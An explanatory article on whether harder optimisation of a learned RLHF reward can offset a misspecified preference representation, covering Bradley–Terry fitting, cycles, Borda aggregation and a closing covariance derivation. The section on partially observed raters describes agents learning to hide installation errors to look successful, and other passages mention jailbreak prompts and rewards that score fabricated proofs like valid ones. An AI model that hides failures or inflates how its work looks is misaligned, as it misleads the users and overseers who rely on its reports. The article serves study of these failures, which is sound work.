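# Can optimising a learned reward harder make up for a misspecified representation of preferences in RLHF?

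## What does RLHF optimise, and what does it mean for the reward to be misspecified?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human comparisons. People look at pairs of outputs and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high scores. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write down but easy to recognise, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers,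 such as mathematics.

RLHF optimises a proxy reward, a learned stand-in for true utility. True utility is whatever the training is meant to increase, and nobody observes it directly. Some errors in the proxy disappear with more data. Others come from the form of the proxy, which may be unable to express what people prefer no matter how many comparisons they supply. Whether optimising harder can make up for this second kind of error depends first on what the optimiser is doing.

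### From one comparison to a trained policy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) follow one item from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The human rater picked GPT-4's answer, perhaps for the correct name, the caution, or just the full sentence, but the comparison records only which answer won.

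The next step turns such choices into numbers. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a head that returns one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect that number to a human choice they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

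If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. Each comparison therefore raises the preferred response's reward relative to the rejected one's, most strongly when the rejected one currently scores higher. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing in isolation, and adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged.

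Liu et al. also write the reward in a simpler form, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), which is a sum of features φ that the language model computes from the text, weighted by η. LLaMA 7B, for example, computes 4,096 features. If the features are held fixed, fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, and two responses with identical features get the same reward whatever the weights. In practice, engineers usually train the features along with the weights, which loosens this restriction but doesn't remove it.

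The policy comes last. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the reference policy, written π₀ below, is the model before reward optimisation. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

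The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x), with λ = 1/β,

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is the old one reweighted by the exponential of the proxy reward, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a reference policy answers "Zuma" 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, and the fitted reward puts Ramaphosa 2 points higher. At λ = 0.5 the share of Ramaphosa answers rises to 64%, at λ = 1 to 83%, and at λ = 2 to 97%. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.12, 0.39 and 0.78 nats.

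Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so real systems approximate this solution by reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors, trained the reward on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. During that last stage, the fitted reward was the only source of information about what the contractors wanted. OpenAI could repeat the cycle with new comparisons from the improved policy, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through PPO.

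### Best-of-n, and optimisation without a separate reward

There is a much simpler way to apply pressure. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It changes no weights, so it avoids the instabilities of reinforcement learning, and raising n raises the pressure. The usual formula for how far it moves from the reference is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

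which comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

The formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound and gives a counterexample to equality with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the policy soon becomes nearly certain to return the good one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when no single response is likely, because the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is under 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore usually a fair approximation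 for paragraphs of free text, but for yes-or-no questions it can badly overstate how far a policy has moved, which matters when plotting quality against KL divergence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. This leaves a loss on the policy alone, which training minimises directly on the human comparisons. The policy's log-ratio to the reference, scaled by β, serves as the reward. DPO therefore avoids reinforcement learning but still assumes that one number per response explains people's choices, as Liu and colleagues point out.

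### Four sources of failure

A policy trained this way can turn out badly for any of four reasons, though people tend to blame "the reward model". A fix for one problem may not help with another.

A misspecified representation is a reward whose form, features or feedback model prevents it from expressing the intended preferences even with unlimited data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an example in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only two-dimensional images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the images. More judgements of the same images would have reinforced the mistake. The remedy is to change the information available to the judges and the reward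 model, for instance by adding a second camera angle.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, isolate this failure by assuming that RLHF has infinite data and perfect optimisation. They prove that if the reward model cannot express the true reward, RLHF still produces a policy strictly worse than the best one in some environments. DPO reaches the best policy in the same situation, provided the policy model can express it, because DPO trains the policy directly on the preferences, without the more limited reward model. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true scalar reward, so it does not guarantee this result for DPO when a single scalar is the wrong description of what people want.

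Showing that a reward is misspecified does not establish how much harm will follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects results on wrong assumptions about how people give feedback, and the damage ranges from drastic to none. It cites work by Skalse and Abate on inferring rewards from behaviour, which found that the assumption that people choose perfectly is not robust to any error, while the weaker assumption that people choose better options more often (the family that includes Bradley–Terry) is robust to a fairly wide range of errors.

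Estimation error comes from limited or noisy data. Suppose that in a hundred comparisons about cooking, the winning answers happen to give temperatures in Celsius. The fitted reward may credit the use of Celsius, but a few thousand more comparisons would correct the mistake. Shi and her colleagues study a stylised two-word task where only k of d features matter. With n comparisons and an estimator that exploits the sparsity, the squared error in reward differences is at most of order k log d / n, so ten times the data cuts the bound to a tenth. DPO needs more data in the same task because its error is of order d / n. More labels or a better estimator can reduce estimation error without changing the kind of reward.

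Under distribution shift, the reward may be accurate on the text it was fitted to and wrong on the text the optimised policy produces. Casper and his co-authors observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, and that the policy will learn to produce the kind of text on which the reward model is inaccurate. Language models trained without a KL penalty often write nonsense that scores highly. Raters had never compared such nonsense, so the data used to fit the reward contained no evidence about it. The usual remedies are to periodically collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, or to keep the policy closer to the initial model.

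Distribution shift and misspecification are harder to separate than the other pairs. If the reward model can express the true reward, and the comparisons cover the whole range of responses well enough to determine it, the fitted reward is right everywhere and moving the policy does no harm. When the reward model is misspecified, however, the best available fit depends on which pairs people judged. Shi and her colleagues show that even when both the reward and the policy are misspecified, a version of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons from the current policy can outperform ordinary RLHF. New labels can therefore move the errors of a bad representation to where they do less harm, without making the representation any richer.

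The fourth source is optimisation error, where the reward ranks the responses correctly but the policy fails to maximise it. Suppose the best response has a 1% chance of appearing in any one sample. Best-of-4 finds it about 4% of the time and best-of-500 about 99% of the time. Because the reward is correct, the extra sampling can only help. Longer training, better exploration and more stable algorithms also address this error, as does a larger policy model when the existing one is too small to produce the responses the reward ranks highest.

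Shi and her colleagues tested both this last case and a weak reward model, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model as the policy and a separate reward model as the ground truth. When they gave RLHF the true reward but froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output head of the reward model, online DPO did better. They used only one small model and three random seeds, and a reward model trained on finite data has some estimation error as well as misspecification. Still, the reversal matches the theory, and it shows that the better method depends on whether the policy or the reward model is limited.

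Ordinary measurements rarely reveal whether a reward is misspecified. Lambert and Calandra (2023) note in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models typically reach at most 60–75% accuracy on comparisons held out from training. A missing feature, too little data or inconsistency among the raters could each produce such a figure. The held-out pairs also come from the old distribution, so accuracy on them doesn't show how well the reward model will judge text written by the optimised policy.

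### The question, stated precisely

Of the four, harder optimisation plainly fixes only optimisation error. It is doubtful whether it can also make up for misspecification. Suppose the true utility is U, and let r be a fitted reward whose form, inputs and assumed model of human choice are all fixed. Optimising r at each level of pressure λ yields a policy with average true utility J(λ). The question is whether J rises as λ grows, and how high it gets.

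Optimising "harder" can mean two things. More optimisation raises λ, or n in best-of-n, and so aims at a different policy. Better optimisation holds λ fixed and comes closer to the exact solution for it, for example by replacing an unstable training run with a stable one. There are also two standards of success. The weaker standard is that the optimised policy beats the reference policy, J(λ) > J(0). A crude reward may well achieve this, since a score that captures half of what people care about can still be a useful guide. The stronger standard is that optimisation *makes up for* the misspecification, meaning that it reaches the true utility a correctly specified reward would have delivered for the same KL divergence. A method can easily meet the weaker standard and still fail the stronger one at every λ. It can also meet the weaker standard at low optimisation pressure and fail it at high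 pressure, if true utility starts to fall while the proxy is still rising (over-optimisation). Lambert and Calandra observe that common practice in reinforcement learning takes a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, which can't be assumed when the reward is misspecified.

A reward is misspecified only relative to a stated target U, and when people disagree, no choice of U is neutral. One of Lambert's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress before giving much the same advice. Some users will want the first and some the second, and a reward fitted to their pooled choices will favour whichever reply wins more often. That reward may be exactly right for the average user but is misspecified for each individual, because it takes no input identifying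 the user. Liu and his co-authors treat the choice among an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal one and some robust aggregate as a decision that has to come before any estimation. Ouyang and his colleagues were open about their choice. They fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and did not claim that these were human values in general.

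## In what ways can a learned reward fail to represent preferences?

Even after someone has decided whose preferences count, a learned reward can misrepresent them in ways that collecting more comparisons won't fix. Pooled choices may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single score can reproduce. The reward model may compute identical features for responses that people find different. The labels may depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater was. Raters may also see only part of what they are judging. These problems often occur together, but they have separate causes, and fixing one can reveal another.

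### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a prompt has a brief answer A, a thorough answer B and a funny answer C. From best to worst, a third of the raters rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is known as a Condorcet cycle in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

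Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these proportions to show why a scalar reward fails. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. For p = 2/3 that is log 2, or about 0.69, so a reward that reproduced all three win rates would need

r(A) − r(B) = log 2, r(B) − r(C) = log 2, r(C) − r(A) = log 2.

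No three rewards satisfy these equations. The left-hand sides add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, but the right-hand sides add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Its expected log loss is 0.057 nats per comparison higher than if it predicted the true rates. More data would not improve the fit, because it would only confirm that the true rate is two thirds.

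A scalar reward can also misfit preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 80% of the time, since the odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1. If A actually beats C only two thirds of the time, the reward can rank the answers correctly but can't match all three preference rates.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward only needs to order responses correctly, because it is used to identify the good ones. This is true of best-of-n, which uses only the order, but less true of training with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward gaps determines how much probability moves. If preferences are cyclic, no correct order exists, which is one motive for methods that drop the scalar reward.

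### Responses with the same features

A reward model's final layer computes the reward from the response's embedding, which is the set of features the model has computed for it. Responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward. Identical embeddings are rare when there are thousands of features, but responses with very similar embeddings will get similar rewards unless the final layer is unusually sensitive to small differences.

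Dong and her co-authors continue their example by giving each response two binary features: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, A and C have the same embedding, so the model has to predict an even split between them, although two thirds of raters prefer C.

Dropping the second feature also hides the cycle, because A and C have the same value of the remaining feature. Against B, A wins two thirds of the time and C wins one third, so the merged group "A or C" wins half the time. With only that feature, the raters appear indifferent, and a constant reward fits these apparent preferences perfectly.

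The embedding matters even more in real datasets because comparisons are sparse. Sun and his colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One such arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of just 130 models. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so a dataset of N responses has about N/2 comparisons. No three individual responses can form a cycle in such data. A cycle can arise only between kinds of response, such as brief, thorough and funny ones, and the embedding determines which responses count as the same kind.

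### How a richer embedding moves the error

Dong and her co-authors measure these two problems with one quantity, the excess loss. This is the reward model's average prediction loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled win rate. For each pair of responses, let p be the true pooled win rate, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same features as this one. Then

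excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost when the embedding merges responses that people treat differently. The second is the agreement cost, the remaining gap between the merged win rates and the scalar reward's predictions. The split is exact because the reward depends only on the features, so it makes a single prediction for all pairs that share them.

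In the three-response example, the one-feature embedding has an embedding loss of 0.057 nats per comparison and no agreement cost. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats. Adding the second feature moves the error from one term to the other without reducing the total.

Dong and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ² / 2) × P, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

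Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃. P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every win rate is at least δ away from one half, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided comparison. If each richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of the one before it, e cannot rise and the guaranteed minimum for P cannot fall, since finer distinctions reveal cycles that a coarser embedding averaged away. The paper concludes that the smallest and largest embeddings can both be suboptimal, and that the best size depends on the dataset.

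A medium-sized embedding can do strictly better than a larger one only if something else goes wrong, such as an imperfect fit, too little data or a constraint on the rewards. If a richer embedding keeps every old distinction, and the final layer can take any values and fits perfectly, the total excess loss cannot increase, because the richer model could copy the coarser model's rewards. Any rise in agreement cost is then at most as large as the fall in embedding loss. The lower bound doesn't rule out a medium-sized embedding doing better, but it shows only that the two floors move in opposite directions. Dong and her co-authors acknowledge that the cycle probability may not rise steadily with dimension.

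In their experiments, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. This happened with synthetic data and with three real datasets, which contain people's ratings of jokes (Jester), people's rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). The synthetic data came from several simulated types of annotator, whose utilities combined a ranking component, a cyclic component that differed between types, and noise. The total of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, though for MT-Bench, the only real dataset with chatbot responses, the paper claims only that this "may" happen.

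The way the rewards were fitted may explain some of the upturn at larger embedding sizes. Gradient descent with shrinking steps may have stopped short of the optimum. The DPO tests kept one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of responses, instead of training a new policy at each embedding size. A reward that isn't fitted at each size can easily get worse as the embedding becomes finer.

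Engineers normally train the embedding and the final layer together, but this does not guarantee the best balance. Dong and her colleagues study a loop that fits a reward, reweights the responses by its exponential, and then fits again on the new mix. With the embedding held fixed, the change in e over one round equals the covariance between a pair's error and the extra weight that the round puts on the pair. If the high-reward responses are the ones that the features describe badly, e grows, and nothing in the training prevents this. The loop stops changing the mix only when all the responses left in it have the same reward, so the reward can no longer rank them. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose.

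That shows that joint training can fail, which is weaker than showing that it usually does. The loop also compounds its reweighting each round and, unlike the standard RLHF objective, does not penalise moving away from the original reference policy.

These results measure how well a reward predicts choices. The experiments did not include optimising a policy against the fitted rewards and judging its answers, so they don't show that a larger excess loss leads to a worse policy. The loss gives a mistake about two terrible answers the same weight as a mistake about the two best, but only the second mistake affects a policy that has stopped producing terrible answers.

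### When raters disagree, the fit holds a vote

Disagreement can distort the reward even when the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Sun and his colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry assumes each response has one fixed utility, each rater adds a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow the same logistic distribution in every comparison. Under these assumptions, people agree about the underlying value and differ only by noise. This doesn't fit users who value the same response differently, such as one who wants a blunt answer and another who wants sympathy.

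Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week or a momentary lapse of judgement. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average rate at which a response beats the others.

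The result follows from the condition for minimising the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large rewards, which does not affect the ranking, the best-fitting reward û satisfies, for every response a,

sum over b of σ(û(a) − û(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The fit therefore has to get each response's average win rate right, though it may get individual pairs wrong. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, the response that wins more often on average must end up with the higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for any response.

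Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted reward (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but 60% of the raters prefer A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing a colour. Three put blue first, but red wins the Borda count 7 to 6.

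Every rater in the table ranks C below B, but including C changes whether A or B comes first. Without C in the comparisons, A beats B 60 to 40. With C included, B wins every comparison against C and overtakes A. Sensitivity to the addition of similar options is a known fault of Borda count, and one of those that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts will carry over to RLHF. It means that the ranking depends partly on which models the engineers sampled to produce the comparisons. If they had mostly paired A with B, A would have ranked first.

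Whether it is a mistake to put B first depends on the target. If the target is the majority's choice, the reward is wrong. If the target is a broadly acceptable answer, B is reasonable, as nobody ranks it last while 40% of people rank A last. If the target is average utility, the comparisons can't show whether B should come first. Suppose the 60% prefer A to B by 1 point and the 40% prefer B by 1 point. Then A is better by 0.2 points on average. If the 40% instead prefer B by 5 points, B is better by 1.4. The labels are identical in both cases, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove more generally that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

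A hypothetical college-admissions chatbot shows how a learned reward can fail a minority of users. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the minority who need the money. Maximising average utility would favour mentioning it, but average utility is not necessarily the better rule in every case. Borda count, the rule RLHF implicitly uses to combine preferences, tends to give less weight to extreme preferences. That hurts poor students who badly need information, but it can also protect against a small faction with extreme and dangerous demands.

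Much disagreement is harmless. If the hidden context amounts to independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response, the fitted reward ranks responses exactly as average utility does. Disagreement causes problems when it is systematic, with one group consistently favouring one kind of answer. A limited reward model can make these problems worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result applies only to unrestricted rewards, and that a linear reward rule cannot implement Borda count. A reward model with a misspecified embedding may therefore not achieve even the compromise that Borda count offers.

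Siththaranjan and his colleagues also tested a real case of hidden context. In some comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the more harmless one. Engineers often pool the two sets without marking which standard applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole dataset, then had each model score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model picked the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model, which is no better than guessing.

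They then trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. The spread is meant to capture disagreement due to hidden context, which doesn't shrink as data grow. For the version that outputs a mean and a variance, the observed text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the pooled data. So it is possible to detect missing context without knowing what it is. But detection alone didn't make the rewards safer, because when responses were ranked by average score, the two distributional models preferred the harmful response slightly more often than the ordinary pooled model did. Ranking by a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of each distribution, reduced that rate to 20.3% for one and 13.4% for the other, with helpfulness accuracy about two percentage points below the ordinary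 pooled model's.

### How likely are cycles, and does RLHF follow majorities?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), by Liu, Long, Shi, Su and Xiao, suggests that cycles in people's preferences are close to unavoidable. According to a summary by Dong and her colleagues, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows.

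In the textbook model, where each annotator ranks the options independently and completely at random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of options grows. Adding annotators alone doesn't have this effect. With three options, a cycle occurs only about 9% of the time, even with an unlimited number of annotators. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so a cycle somewhere among them is plausible.

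However, a cycle among some responses may do little damage. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three, so the average win rate around the cycle can't exceed two thirds. The example at the start of this section is therefore as strong as a balanced cycle of three can be. If nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a nonsensical one, that comparison can be part of such a cycle only if the other two are much closer, with an average win rate of little more than one half. We should therefore expect cycles mainly among responses that divide people fairly evenly, such as those on matters of style or politics.

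*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers, is more reassuring. According to Dong and her colleagues, it shows that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies two conditions that the 60/40 example violates. Condorcet consistency requires that a response that beats every other by majority gets the highest reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majorities on all the pairs form a ranking, the reward follows it.

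This holds in a dataset where every pair has exactly one label. Each win rate is then either 0 or 1. If the labels on n responses form a consistent ranking, the top response has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on, so Borda count reproduces that ranking. But the "majority" on each pair is now one person's choice. In the 60/40 example, a randomly chosen rater will pick B over A 40% of the time. When that happens, a reward that follows the label agrees with the majority of the labels but goes against what most people want.

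Most pairs in real datasets get only one label, so the datasets literally meet the single-evaluator condition, but nearly all possible pairs are unlabelled. The reward model fills these gaps by treating responses with similar embeddings alike, which again pools the judgements of many different people. The averaging behind the Borda result can therefore return in how the model ranks kinds of response. The two papers don't contradict each other in any case. When the majorities form a cycle, there is no majority ranking for the reward to follow, so the reassuring result doesn't cover the order of the responses in that cycle.

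### When raters cannot see what happened

In the cases so far, the raters know what they are choosing between. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead studies a policy that acts on the full situation while the evaluator sees only part of it. For instance, a software agent may run hundreds of commands while the user reads only a log. The paper assumes a single evaluator with one fixed reward function, which excludes disagreement and cycles. The evaluator uses its observations to form a belief about what probably happened, then makes Bradley–Terry choices based on the expected value under that belief.

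With unlimited data and deterministic observations, RLHF learns a reward that measures how good things look to the evaluator, so a policy that maximises this reward maximises apparent success.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. When the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped that step or hid a failure. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points and happens half the time, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it, and skipping the step is worth 0. If the evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that a log with no installation message hides a failure, they value that log at −1.8. Leaving errors visible has a true average value of 2.5, and the evaluator also rates it at 2.5 on average.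 Hiding errors has a true average value of 2, but the evaluator rates it at 4.1 on average. With these values, RLHF will teach the agent to hide its errors unless the evaluator believes the chance of a hidden failure is at least five in six when the log has no installation message.

Lang and his co-authors call this deceptive inflation, where the policy increases the evaluator's overestimate of its performance and so scores higher on the learned reward. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy gives up true reward to correct an underestimate. In their second example, the log shows nothing by default after a successful installation, and a suspicious evaluator may conclude that the agent did nothing. The agent therefore learns to print long, detailed logs that the user would rather not read. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for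 the true one must show at least one of these faults relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also optimal for the learned reward. The same applies to DPO, which fits the same choices. Both examples are deliberately tiny, but Lang and his co-authors also cite experiments in which language models came to mislead evaluators who had limited time or information.

The excess loss used by Dong and her colleagues doesn't detect this failure. The learned reward can predict every choice the evaluator makes with perfect calibration, so that both the embedding loss and the agreement cost are zero, even though those choices don't track the target. Accuracy on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the failure either, because the held-out labels come from people with the same blind spots.

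One response is to model what the evaluator believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that this can work, within limits. Even if the beliefs are known exactly and the data are unlimited, the evaluator's choices can't distinguish two rewards if the average difference between them, under the evaluator's beliefs, is the same whatever the evaluator observes. In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command. The choices therefore determine only the average value of these two outcomes, and a reward that gives a very high value to success with the hiding command fits the data as well as the true one. An agent trained on that reward would go on hiding errors. In the example with the long logs, this ambiguity disappears and the choices determine the true values.

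In a small simulation with four settings of these examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the true reward was still ambiguous there under their theory. The correction also requires knowing what the evaluator would believe after every possible observation, which is hard to know outside a toy problem. The paper proves that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but only when there is no such ambiguity. When there is, the evaluator needs another source of information, such as occasional access to the full record or a way to question the agent about what it did.

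## Why can a stronger optimiser not recover what the reward leaves out?

In the graphics example, two different rewards fitted the evaluator's choices equally well, and training the agent harder on either one would not have shown which was right. The same problem arises whenever the learned reward is compatible with more than one account of what people want, because optimisation changes the policy without adding information about people's preferences.

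1. The optimiser's only inputs are the learned reward and the reference policy.
2. Two different true utilities, U₁ and U₂, lead to the same learned reward and the same reference policy.
3. A procedure given the same inputs returns the same policy (or, if it uses random numbers, the same distribution over policies).
4. No single policy is best under both U₁ and U₂.

The procedure therefore falls short of the best policy under at least one of the two utilities. This holds for PPO, best-of-n and any future method, at every λ, because the argument doesn't depend on how the procedure works.

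In the earlier 60/40 split between answers A and B, A is better by 0.2 points on average if every preference is worth 1 point, but B is better by 1.4 if the minority's preferences are worth 5 each. Bradley–Terry gives A a reward 0.41 higher in both cases, so optimisation moves the policy towards A. Starting from an even split between the answers, full optimisation cuts the average shortfall from the better answer from 0.1 points to zero in the first case, but doubles it from 0.7 to 1.4 in the second. A procedure that allowed for both cases could choose A one time in eight, which loses 0.175 points in either case, and no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss from these comparisons.

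The premise most open to dispute is that different utilities can produce the same reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compression of what people value, in which many different behaviours get the same score. One of its examples is a flawed reward that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal scores. If a reward model computes the same features for both, and both appear equally often in the comparisons, swapping their true values would leave the fitted reward unchanged. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a similar point about prediction models in general. Once a model gives two cases the same output, every later rule that uses only that output must treat them alike.

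The argument doesn't apply to procedures with more inputs. New comparisons, a second camera or a reward model with better features may distinguish U₁ from U₂, but the improvement then comes from the added information. DPO is a partial exception because it can use a distinction that the comparisons contain but a separate reward model would lose. It has no advantage when the comparisons are the same under U₁ and U₂, as in the 60/40 case.

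The argument also does not show how large the shortfall is, or whether optimising harder increases or reduces it. A short calculation answers the second question for the exact solution of the RLHF objective.

### What a little more pressure does

Take a single prompt. The optimised policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(λ r(y)) and rescales, so its average true utility is

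J(λ) = N(λ) / Z(λ), where N(λ) = Σ π₀(y) U(y) exp(λ r(y)) and Z(λ) = Σ π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)).

Differentiating with respect to λ multiplies each term of both sums by r(y). N′/Z is therefore the average of U × r under the current policy, and Z′/Z is the average of r. The quotient rule then gives

J′(λ) = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = average of (U × r) − (average of U) × (average of r) = Cov(U, r).

Optimising the proxy reward harder raises true utility, J, as long as the covariance between true utility and the proxy reward is positive under the current policy. J stops rising when the covariance reaches zero and falls when it is negative.

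Replacing U with r gives the rate at which the average proxy reward changes with λ. This rate is the variance of r, which can't be negative, so the average proxy reward can't fall as λ increases, even if average true utility does.

With many prompts, J′ is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model can correlate well with quality across a dataset merely because it scores answers to easy prompts higher. This correlation contributes nothing to J′, because the policy only chooses between responses to a given prompt.

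The covariance can also be written in terms of pairs:

Cov(U, r) = ½ × average of (U(y) − U(y′)) × (r(y) − r(y′)),

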